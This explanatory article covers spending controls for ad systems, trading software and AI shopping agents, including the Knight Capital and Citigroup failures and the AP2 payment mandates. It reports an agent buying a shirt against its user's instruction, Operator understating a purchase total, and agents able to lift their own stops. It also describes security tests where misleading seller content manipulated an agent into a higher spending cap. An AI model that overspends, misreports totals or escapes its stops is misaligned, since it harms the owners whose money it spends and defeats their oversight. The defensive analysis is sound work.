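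### Late conversions and thin data

Alerts based on cost per sale are especially unreliable. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists noisy alerts, delayed conversions and the agent's confident mistakes among the difficulties of building such an agent.

A delay between clicks and recorded sales can make a healthy campaign look like it is failing. Suppose a shop spends $100 an hour on advertising and makes four sales an hour. Each sale reaches the advertising system three hours after the click. At noon the owner doubles the spending. Until 3 p.m. the system shows $200 an hour against four sales, so the cost per sale seems to have risen from $25 to $50. The trigger can avoid this false alarm by comparing sales with spending from three hours earlier, but it will then detect a real failure three hours late.

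Anomalies are also harder to detect in campaigns with few sales, because chance changes their totals by a larger percentage. A campaign that averages 100 sales a week will usually make between 80 and 120 by chance alone, which is up to 20% either way. One that averages 25 will usually make between 15 and 35, or up to 40% either way.

Levelbrook's *The Number Was Green, So the Agent Stayed Quiet* (2026) describes an AI agent that refuses to judge a campaign on too little data. In one example, a campaign earned $3.11 in sales for each dollar of advertising, above its target of $3.00, but the agent withheld judgment because the campaign had only 19 conversions. The agent requires at least 100 conversions for a campaign and about 25 for each advertising channel. The campaign must also have spent a minimum amount and completed enough of its planned run. Ordinary code applies these tests and does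 all the arithmetic, and the language model only writes up the results. Levelbrook's author, a software engineer, calls the thresholds simple heuristics and suggests replacing them with a statistical estimate of uncertainty.

It is sensible for the agent not to judge a channel with fewer than 25 conversions, since a few lucky sales are a poor reason to move money. The agent also leaves these channels out of any budget reallocation. But a faulty campaign that buys worthless clicks may never reach 25 conversions, so it would keep spending without being judged. A spending alarm is a necessary backup because it needs no sales data.

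### Why sale days defeat a simple baseline

A shop that normally spends $100 an hour on advertising might set its alarm at three times its hourly average over the past seven days, or $300. On Black Friday it deliberately spends $500 an hour, and the alarm goes off all day. Raising the threshold to $600 for the day stops the false alarms, but a fault that adds less than $100 an hour would not trigger the alarm.

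The sale also distorts the baseline for the next week. With one day at $500 an hour and six at $100, the seven-day average is $157, which raises the alarm threshold to $471. A fault that quadruples spending to $400 an hour then goes undetected. Using the median (the middle value) of the seven days fixes this because it stays at $100 despite the one unusual day.

The median doesn't help on the sale day itself. Last year's sale is a weak comparison because it is a single day, and the business may have doubled in size since. Comparing campaigns with each other doesn't help much either, because a sale and a platform-wide fault can both raise spending in every campaign at once. A planned figure is usually better. If the owner intends to spend $500 an hour on Black Friday, an alarm threshold of $750 makes sense for that day, provided the threshold returns to $300 afterwards.

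### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Advertising platforms publish little about how well their alarms work, but financial regulators have described two trading failures in detail. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a stockbroker lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012.

Knight's software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installed a new version on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders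 after customers' orders were filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold another $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. Its eventual loss averaged more than $10 million per minute of trading.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the old function by name. Nobody acted on these warnings. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

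The firm also had a $2 million limit on positions in the account that received the unwanted trades, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average pace, the trades would have passed the limit in under a second, so enforcing it should have ended the failure almost immediately. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't show the limits, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

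Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technical staff tried to repair the system while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London business had more automatic controls, and they blocked most of a much larger mistake. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares on May 2, 2022, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

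The trader checked one field to confirm the value. The software should have calculated that value by multiplying the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so it used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, 65 of the warnings came from hard limits that the trader couldn't override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. One of these concerned the order's total value, but because the price feed was missing, it showed only that the system couldn't find the value. A final confirmation did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

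| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after hard limits on individual stocks | $196 billion |
| Left after checks for missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
| Not suspended by automatic controls during trading | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

Trading lasted about 14 minutes, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within the first five. Citigroup lost $48 million. The software was spreading the sale of the remaining $189 billion over the day, which acted as a rate limit and kept actual sales below 1% of that amount. The loss would probably have been far larger if the software had sent the full amount to the market at once.

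A hard limit on the order's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had none until eleven days after the incident, when Citigroup set one at $4 billion. That limit would have blocked the order on entry, but it is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would not catch an error that left the order under $4 billion.

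A temporary change had also weakened another control in the trading software, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident more than two years later. A shop that loosens its alarm for Black Friday can avoid the same risk by giving the change an expiry date.

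### Warnings that people ignored

Citigroup's monitoring staff could have stopped the trade sooner. Its software produced 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but the usual team was on leave. The covering team, which normally watched clients' orders, was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own trade. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

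The order of alerts matters too. In an earlier incident, in May 2018, the same bank lost $2.7 million when staff noticed a rejected order too late. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the monitoring software didn't rank alerts by value or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence.

Marketing has less evidence of this kind. *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey by an advertising technology company. The survey is little evidence of whether marketers would ignore an alarm, because it covers recommendations rather than warnings, and marketers may have good reasons to reject a platform's advice on spending their money.

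The trading cases are stronger evidence but are biased, because regulators investigate days when warnings failed. Nobody counted the mistakes that traders corrected after reading a pop-up. Knight's emails and Citigroup's pop-up also had design faults other than the number of warnings. Still, an owner can't rely on a warning to stop a failure if staff can dismiss the warning unread or if it reaches people who don't expect to act on it.

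### Checks before an order leaves

In the United States, brokers with direct access to a stock exchange must have controls that block bad orders before they reach the market. SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the requirement, known as Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. The text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). It covers only securities, but its main requirements translate easily to a shop or an AI agent:

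| What the broker's controls must do | Equivalent for a shop or AI agent |
|---|---|
| reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, for each customer and the whole firm | a spend cap on the whole account, checked before each purchase |
| reject orders outside set price or size limits | a maximum bid or purchase price |
| apply those limits to single orders or over a short period | an hourly limit |
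| reject orders that look like duplicates | a limit on identical retries |
| stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control | a limit that the agent can't change |

A limit on the size of a single order would have been enough at Citigroup, but Knight needed other checks. Its 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, so an ordinary size limit would have let them through. A check for duplicates, or a comparison of the shares traded with the shares customers had ordered, would have caught them.

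The rule also requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but the SEC found it defective because it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The firm's reviews were also inadequate, because compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked but didn't consider what would happen if the software that sent orders to the market malfunctioned. After one of its desks accidentally traded on test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed little beyond that fault. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

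Setting appropriate limits remains difficult. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, found that firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits and had not documented their reasons, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) adds that FINRA thinks AI agents may need new oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

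### How an automatic stop should behave

An automatic stop should block spending by default. If the software can't calculate the value of an order, it should reject the order. Citigroup's software instead displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. For an AI agent, a separate program could grant it $50 at the start of each hour, so that if the program breaks, the agent gets no more money. If the agent can instead spend until another program stops it, a failure in that program removes the protection.

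A triggered stop should stay in force until a person lifts it. The $47,000 loop shows how much an hourly restart can cost. The person needs to know what caused the failure, or the system may fail again. Restarting one campaign on a small budget is a cheap way to test a repair. Knight would have lost much less if it had disconnected first and repaired the software afterwards.

If an agent needs human approval to act, the software has to enforce that requirement. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, responds to an executive at the advertising group WPP Media who said that people should be involved in every task an agent performs. Brinsa believes she means it but asks whether the software enforces it. An agent that can lift its own stop can resume without approval, even if its instructions require it.

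A stop must also deal with what the program has already done. The FCA notes that Britain's rules require trading firms to have a "kill" function that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders. Yet Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel one order. A kill function also can't undo completed trades. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted stock after its software stopped, and its final loss depended on the prices it could get for that stock.

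In commerce, the right action depends on the system. Pausing an advertising campaign stops new bids, although some charges may arrive later. Stopping a repricer leaves its last prices in place, as happened to RepricerExpress's customers, so the stop should also restore the last known good prices or take the goods off sale. Stopping an AI agent doesn't shut down the servers it has rented, so the owner needs a record, kept outside the agent, of everything it has ordered, and a way to cancel those orders without going through the agent.

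### The cost of stopping by mistake

At the agency with 10,000 campaigns, an automatic stop would wrongly pause 240 campaigns a day to catch one real failure. If each wrong pause costs $20 in lost profit, the stop is worthwhile only if it saves more than $4,800 a day on the failing campaign. It would have been worthwhile for the clothes seller, who could have saved $11,500. A plumber with a $200 daily budget can lose at most $400 in a day on Google, so the budget is enough protection.

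The agency can reduce these costs with two thresholds, such as an alert at three times normal spending and an automatic stop at ten times. It can also cut a suspicious campaign back to its usual spending instead of to zero. A false alarm then loses only the extra sales, and a real fault wastes no more than an ordinary day's budget. A similar cutback wouldn't work for a repricer that has priced a phone at a penny, because every sale at that price loses money.

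Wrongly stopping a campaign costs the most on the busiest days. If each wrong stop on Black Friday costs $2,000 in profit, 240 of them cost $480,000. A shop can afford extra staffing for a few days a year, so it could have people watch the alerts on those days and reserve the automatic stop for extreme cases.

A stop can also do harm by blocking only part of a plan. In Citigroup's 2018 incident, a client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares. They didn't see that the exchange had also rejected the sale until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, causing the $2.7 million loss. Similarly,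 an AI agent could book a flight and then reach its spending limit before booking the hotel. It can avoid this by checking the total price against the limit before buying either.

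## Payment permissions for AI agents

If an owner tells an AI agent to keep a trip under $500, the agent will comply only if the model keeps track of the instruction, adds up the costs correctly and doesn't let a later message override it. A limit in the payment system doesn't depend on the model. If the agent's card has a $500 limit, the card issuer compares each charge with what is left of the limit and declines any charge that exceeds it.

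OpenAI's Operator understated the total when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, so it would probably have exceeded a $25 limit in its instructions even if it had tried to follow them. A card with a $25 limit would have declined the charge. Brinsa makes the same distinction for advertising, between asking an agent to stay within budget and enforcing a cap in the platform that makes the purchase.

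Some instructions are hard to express as a spending limit. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. Weeks earlier, the person had given the agent's software access to a shop account, and that permission still covers checkout. The shop sees a valid permission and fills the order because the company that runs the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy. A $30 card limit wouldn't have prevented the purchase. The shop or the payment company needed to know what the person had authorised for this task. A mandate, a signed digital record of what a person has authorised an AI agent to buy and within what limits, is meant to provide that information.

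### One purchase under AP2

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version also covers purchases that an agent makes while the buyer is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of one pair of limited-edition shoes, from one shop, for at most $200 and within an hour. It works like this:

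1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate sets the $200 maximum and names the shop that may receive the money. Both expire after an hour.
2. A screen called the trusted surface shows these terms to the buyer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen then signs both mandates. They are "open" mandates, because they set limits for a purchase that doesn't exist yet. Each also contains a code that ties it to this agent.
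3. The buyer leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed checkout for one pair at $199.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact checkout. Both contain a hash of it, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters the document.
5. The credential provider, which holds the buyer's payment details, checks the payment mandates. The price is below $200, the shop is the right one and the hour hasn't passed, so it issues a payment token for this purchase.
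6. The shop checks the product and quantity against the checkout mandates. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt. If they reject the purchase, the receipt gives the error instead.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from the trusted surface and requires every check to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input. If the price rises to $230, a seller might persuade the agent to pay the extra $30, but the credential provider's code will still reject the payment.

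A buyer who stays until the end can approve the final basket directly. The shop or the credential provider can bring an absent buyer back to confirm a purchase, for instance when the request doesn't name a specific product.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the buyer approved, what the shop offered and what each company accepted. AP2 doesn't set rules for keeping these records or deciding who pays for an unwanted purchase. The evidence is weaker when the company that provides the agent signs the mandate for the buyer with its own key, which AP2 allows and which happens in the sample purchase. The signature then proves only that this company recorded an approval. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents like these to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require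 records that connect the agent, the shop and the payment service.

A shop that required a mandate would have refused the shirt order, because the person never approved a purchase. But in Google's shopping protocol, UCP, the AP2 rules apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. An owner who relies on mandates therefore has to make sure the agent can't pay another way, such as with a saved card.

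### Limits that are missing or not enforced

Most of the limits in an open mandate are optional, and leaving one out removes the restriction. A mandate without a list of shops allows the agent to pay any shop. For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the owner set how often the agent may buy, how many times, and a total budget. The most it can spend is then

the smaller of (total budget) and (maximum per purchase × number of purchases)

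If the owner allows 12 monthly purchases of up to $200 each, the agent can spend up to $2,400, or $1,000 if the owner also sets a $1,000 budget. If the owner allows purchases on demand and doesn't set a number of purchases or a budget, total spending has no limit until the mandate expires, and the expiry date is also optional.

A total budget is also harder to enforce than a maximum price. Software can check a $199 purchase against a $200 maximum by reading the mandate, but it can enforce a $1,000 budget only by keeping a running total of earlier purchases. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose software checks agents' payments, says in its documentation that it records AP2's budget and repetition limits but doesn't enforce them yet. An owner should test a total limit before relying on it, though one vendor isn't evidence about the whole industry.

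A spending limit can also fail if a program misreads its units. AP2 defines the maximum price in cents, so $200 appears as 20000 in the sample mandate. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a $20,000 purchase. A Citigroup trader made a similar error in 2022 by entering a sensible number in the wrong field.

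### Cards, tokens and other schemes

The simplest alternative is a virtual card number that works only once or at only one shop, up to a set amount. The issuer enforces the limit, and any shop that takes cards can accept the card without new software. But the issuer normally sees only the shop and the amount, so a $50 supermarket card meant for eggs could also buy champagne. An AP2 checkout mandate can list the permitted products.

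Visa and Mastercard offer tokens that agents can use in place of a card number. The network can tie a token to one agent, so the bank can cancel that agent's access without replacing the card. Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents, Visa CLI, in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Verifying an agent helps a shop distinguish it from an impostor, but a verified agent can still buy something its owner didn't want.

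Card payments don't routinely carry information about what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has released for comment a draft framework that would make this information available to the companies involved in a payment.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Eco, a payments vendor, places ACP at the checkout stage and AP2 at the authorisation stage, so a purchase could in principle use both. Under ACP, the agent's platform passes on a payment token that works only at one shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. ACP's best-known use was ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which OpenAI withdrew.

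People in the UK can already approve a series of bank payments in advance. TrueLayer's *VRP integration checklist* describes variable recurring payments, in which the customer authorises maximum amounts and a frequency. A business can then collect payments within those limits without asking again. Variable recurring payments work on the same principle as AP2's open mandates, although they weren't designed for AI agents.

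AP2 is less established than its list of supporters suggests. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August 2026 security study by Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, found a partial implementation by Google but no complete public deployment to test.

| Method | What it can limit | Who enforces the limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use or single-shop card | amount, shop, number of uses | card issuer | in ordinary use |
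| Visa and Mastercard agent tokens | which agent can pay, and any spending limits attached | card network and issuer | products exist; EMVCo's common framework is a draft |
| ACP | shop, amount, expiry | payment processor | published; ChatGPT's Instant Checkout removed in March |
| AP2 | products, shop, amount, expiry, repetition, total | shop, credential provider, payment processor | version 0.2; no complete public deployment found by August |
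| UK variable recurring payments | amount and frequency | customer's bank | available in the UK only |

These methods will probably coexist. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, and McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes an effort to connect three companies' systems. Until the methods share a running total, each will count only its own payments, so an agent with a $500 limit on each of three methods can spend $1,500.

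The same problem can arise within one scheme. Dakota, a payments company, explains that if each recipient has a separate budget, adding a recipient raises the total an agent can spend. With $100 for each of five suppliers, the agent can spend $500. Adding a sixth raises the total to $600, although no existing supplier's budget has changed. Dakota therefore refuses to add a recipient unless the mandate also has an overall ceiling. Swapping one recipient for another counts as adding, because the new one starts with an unspent budget.

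### Bad purchases within the limit

A mandate limits what an agent can spend, but the agent can still spend badly within that limit. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a limit on each purchase would have allowed any batch of tungsten cubes that cost less than the limit, and the loss came later, when the agent priced the cubes below cost. Payment permissions also don't limit the discounts an agent gives customers.

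A list of acceptable products helps prevent unwanted purchases only if the owner knows in advance which products to list. An owner who wants a particular pair of shoes can name it, but one who wants a comfortable chair would have to inspect the chairs first, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

A limit on each purchase can look strict and still allow heavy spending through many small purchases. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a $5 limit per call would have allowed a call of average cost. A total budget of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds at its average speed, if the supplier had counted the calls as they happened.

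A spending limit can also raise the price if the seller learns it. A seller that knows an agent may pay up to $200 for a $150 item has a reason to ask for $200. AP2 puts the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies instead of the shop. This helps keep the limit from the seller, but the agent could still reveal it while bargaining.

### Security tests and the banks' warning

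A purchase can go against the buyer's wishes even when every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk in at least one type of system. They demonstrated all eight in a test system they built. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. Misleading terms from the seller, combined with a weakened check inside the agent, led the user to approve a maximum of $80. The seller then charged $80 for the same camera.

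The payment checks worked in that case, because $80 was within the signed limit. The fault was that $50 had become $80 before the user signed. The researchers recommend using ordinary code to reject a maximum above the user's own limit. Eight outside experts who rated samples of the threats reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This supports the severity assessment but doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed in real shops.

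Tests of AP2's first version found that malicious content could manipulate an agent's product rankings and that someone could reuse a mandate. The second version added defences against reuse. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) applies mathematical checks to the written rules of AP2, ACP and two other protocols. It notes that earlier security research focused on AP2 and x402, a protocol for digital-currency payments. A lack of published attacks on ACP would therefore be weak evidence that it is safer.

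NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank warned in September 2026 that shopping through AI agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data. They found that customers fear agents "may buy the wrong thing or spend too much", according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The banks also said customers were enthusiastic about the technology, but that it was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

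The banks worry about agents that ask for customers' card details and type them into websites. An ordinary card number isn't restricted to one shop or task, so an agent that has one can bypass the restrictions described above. The banks also worry that agents will steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections. They have a commercial interest here, since they lose business if agents avoid their cards. But their proposal to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction is useful, because a bank can apply special limits to agents only if it knows an agent is paying.

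Some large American banks are restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts, according to *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026). These restrictions address a risk that card limits don't cover, since an agent signed in as the customer may be able to transfer money directly. They may also stop an agent from doing something useful, such as checking the balance before it buys.

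### Agents in live advertising campaigns

Bidding software spends a budget that a person has set, but an AI agent with access to the advertiser's account may be able to raise that budget or launch another campaign. MediaPost's *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (2026) reports that marketers are happy to let AI analyse results and draft advertisements, but much less comfortable letting it control budgets, adjust bids or make other important changes without supervision. Their caution about bids is surprising, since most of Google's advertisers already used automated bidding in 2021. Their caution about budgets makes more sense, because daily budgets limited many advertisers' losses when Meta's bidding failed in 2023.

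Advertising agencies say people remain in charge. On November 13, 2026, Index Exchange, which runs a marketplace for advertising space, published an account of a panel on the subject. According to Brinsa, an executive from WPP Media described one agent that builds campaigns and another that handles governance, with a person giving final approval. Dentsu, another agency group, was testing an agent on active campaigns, including setting them up. An executive from a third group, Omnicom, said the most sophisticated buyers first give agents low-risk work, such as finding advertising space, before letting them make budget decisions.

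Brinsa proposes testing these claims by checking whether the campaign can go live before the person approves it. The software should also require new approval if anyone makes a major change after the first approval. An agent that only monitors campaigns needs no permission to change them, and one that prepares campaigns can do so without permission to activate them.

The panel offered little evidence that human approval catches mistakes. Dentsu's test reportedly improved the cost per booking by about 40%, but the account also quotes a Dentsu executive as saying the team could work 40% faster and doesn't explain how the two figures are related. Neither figure measures how many errors a reviewer stopped. IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, is developing rules for buying agents, and the latest version is still a draft. An executive at Onetag, a company working with IAB Tech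 Lab, says the rules include approval steps and price checks for certain actions.

### Approving every purchase, or only the large ones

Approving every purchase gives the owner a chance to stop an unwanted one whatever it costs, but it takes time. If a wrong purchase wastes its full price, a review is worthwhile when

price × chance of a mistake × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

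Suppose a review takes two minutes of a person's time, worth $1, the agent gets one purchase in 50 wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. The review then pays for itself on purchases above $62.50. If the reviewer tires of constant requests and catches only 20%, that threshold rises to $250. Asking about every small purchase can therefore make reviews of large ones less reliable.

Some agents make too many purchases for a person to approve each one. At two minutes each, the accounting agent's 15,000 calls would have taken a person 500 hours to approve. A threshold alone would have let them all through, because each call was cheap. The owner also needs to limit the total the agent can spend without approval. With a $60 threshold and a $200 daily limit, the agent can waste at most $200 a day on purchases that nobody has reviewed.

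The software should count the whole commitment of a subscription against the $60 threshold, since $15 a month adds up to $180 over a year. A promise to pay later, such as Project Vend's onion contract, also needs a review. A first payment to an unfamiliar shop may deserve one too, even if it is small.

AP2 can support this arrangement. The owner signs an open mandate for purchases up to $60 and approves the final basket for anything above that. Approving a final basket is safer than approving a range, as the $80 camera shows, but the approval screen must get the total from the shop, not the agent. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve its own total for the eggs, he might have agreed and still paid almost $12 more.

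## Who bears the loss

When limits and approvals fail, the loss often falls on someone other than the company whose software failed, and whoever pays has the strongest reason to prevent the next failure. After RepricerExpress sent prices of 1p to Amazon in December 2014, the shops using it bore the cost of the goods that had already shipped.

### What sellers and advertisers got back

*DERRY COMPANY IN MORE TROUBLE OVER 1P AMAZON PRICING ERROR* (John, 2014) reports that RepricerExpress apologised and said Amazon would compensate the sellers. Amazon then told Go2Games by email that it would not reimburse anyone "as of now" and that the retailer should contact the software firm. Sellers said RepricerExpress hadn't offered them compensation either.

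Amazon could fairly say that it only displayed the prices it received, but it also shipped the goods. Daniel Pizzey, who estimated his baby clothing company's loss at £25,000 to £30,000, saw 30 to 40 orders a minute, some for 40 or 50 of the same item. He thought Amazon should have questioned such orders before sending them out. Only Amazon could have stopped those parcels, and it would have had more reason to try if it had been liable for the loss.

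Meta paid more, but unevenly. Two weeks after the overspending of April 2023, six agency executives told AdExchanger that Meta had led them to expect refunds of half to two-thirds of the day's spending. Meta reviewed each account separately and didn't alert affected advertisers. It asked for weeks of records showing what each account normally spent and earned. The clothing seller who lost $12,500 sent only a short request with the total, and Meta rejected it within days.

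Larger advertisers had account representatives who admitted the fault and could forward a claim. When refunds began in May, the amounts varied without explanation, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Search Engine Land. Agency staff told Bloomberg that in earlier cases, big spenders and people with contacts at Meta had done better. This evidence is anecdotal, but a process that depends on paperwork and contacts would favour large companies.

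The executives expected to be repaid in advertising credit instead of cash. AdExchanger's *How Facebook Profits From Overspending Errors; And, Speaking Of … (Hi, Google)* reports that after later failures, advertisers were lucky to get 90% back, also as credit. Google gave credit to customers it had overcharged for some ad impressions in the second half of 2023.

Credit is worth less than cash to a business that is short of money. If the clothes seller had received $7,500 in credit and spent $100 a day, she would have needed 75 days to use it, and she was borrowing to cover a $12,000 shortfall. Meta would have kept her $12,500 and owed her only future advertising. AdExchanger suggests that the repeated overspending looks like a strategy, but it has no evidence of intent. Still, the refunds give Meta less reason to prevent the next failure than full repayment in cash would.

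### Why real advertisements are hard to reclaim

In April 2023, Meta showed advertisers' ads to real people, which AdExchanger calls "legit inventory", and most accounts probably stayed within the daily limit Meta's rules allowed. The advertisers therefore had to argue that the impressions were worth much less than they cost, whereas an advertiser whose clicks came from bots can say that it received nothing.

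Suppose a shop usually makes $3 in sales for each dollar of advertising. On the day of the fault, it spends $10,000 and makes $1,000 in sales. At its usual rate, those sales would have required $333 of advertising, so a fair refund would be $9,667. But the platform can reply that the advertisement was poor or demand was weak that day, and a new advertiser has no earlier results for comparison.

The same principle protects companies that sell advertising space. When a Google trainee ran a yellow rectangle as an ad by mistake, Google agreed to bear the loss and pay the publishers because they had shown it.

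### When a buyer can keep a mistaken price

Under many online shops' terms, an order becomes a contract only when the shop dispatches the goods. Until then, the shop can cancel a mistaken sale. Once there is a contract, the shop usually has to honour even a very low price, unless the law of mistake excuses it.

Singapore's courts have applied that law to online shopping and automated trading. Their rules build on English law, and the mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. He had to keep them unless their age was part of the deal or the farmer knew he thought it was. A price is always a term, so a seller who types the wrong price has a better case than a buyer who misjudges the goods.

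The outcome depends on what the buyer knew. If the buyer knew that the price was a mistake, there is no contract. If the buyer didn't know but should have, a Singapore court can set the contract aside, but only if the buyer unconscionably took advantage of the mistake. English courts probably can't do this. A buyer who had no reason to suspect a mistake can keep the bargain.

*Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, decided on appeal in 2005, concerned a printer worth S$3,854 that a website had listed for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, worth about S$6.2 million, for S$106,000. The courts found that the buyers had known about the mistake, so the seller didn't have to deliver.

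A buyer can't avoid this result just by claiming to have believed the price. Under the test repeated in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judge can use the circumstances, including the buyer's experience and what a reasonable person would have known, to infer that the buyer knew the price was a mistake. Ordering hundreds of office printers at under 2% of their value is good evidence that the buyer knew.

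By that test, the shopper who ordered 59 phones at a penny each in 2014 could hardly have held the seller to the price. But enforcing a legal right against thousands of customers is expensive. The toy seller Martin Le Corre lost an estimated £31 to £63 an order, so suing each customer would probably have cost more than it recovered.

Sellers also have little legal protection against smaller errors. The false £4.49 shipping charge made a £50 item 9% cheaper, which looks like an ordinary discount. A buyer would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the seller would have had to accept the loss or claim it from whoever supplied the wrong data.

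### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In the Quoine case, no person decided to buy or sell. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, the standing offers that let other people trade. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its own trading program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade the digital currency ether for bitcoin.

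By April 19, few offers remained. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. One of the remaining sellers was B2C2, a trading company whose program normally based its price on the 20 best offers. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few offers.

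B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. At the market price, the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible. Quoine had stated in a separate notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice gave it no contractual right to do so. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known it.

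The court had to decide whose knowledge mattered, because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that a deterministic program like B2C2's does only what it was programmed to do, so the court should examine what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The questions were whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

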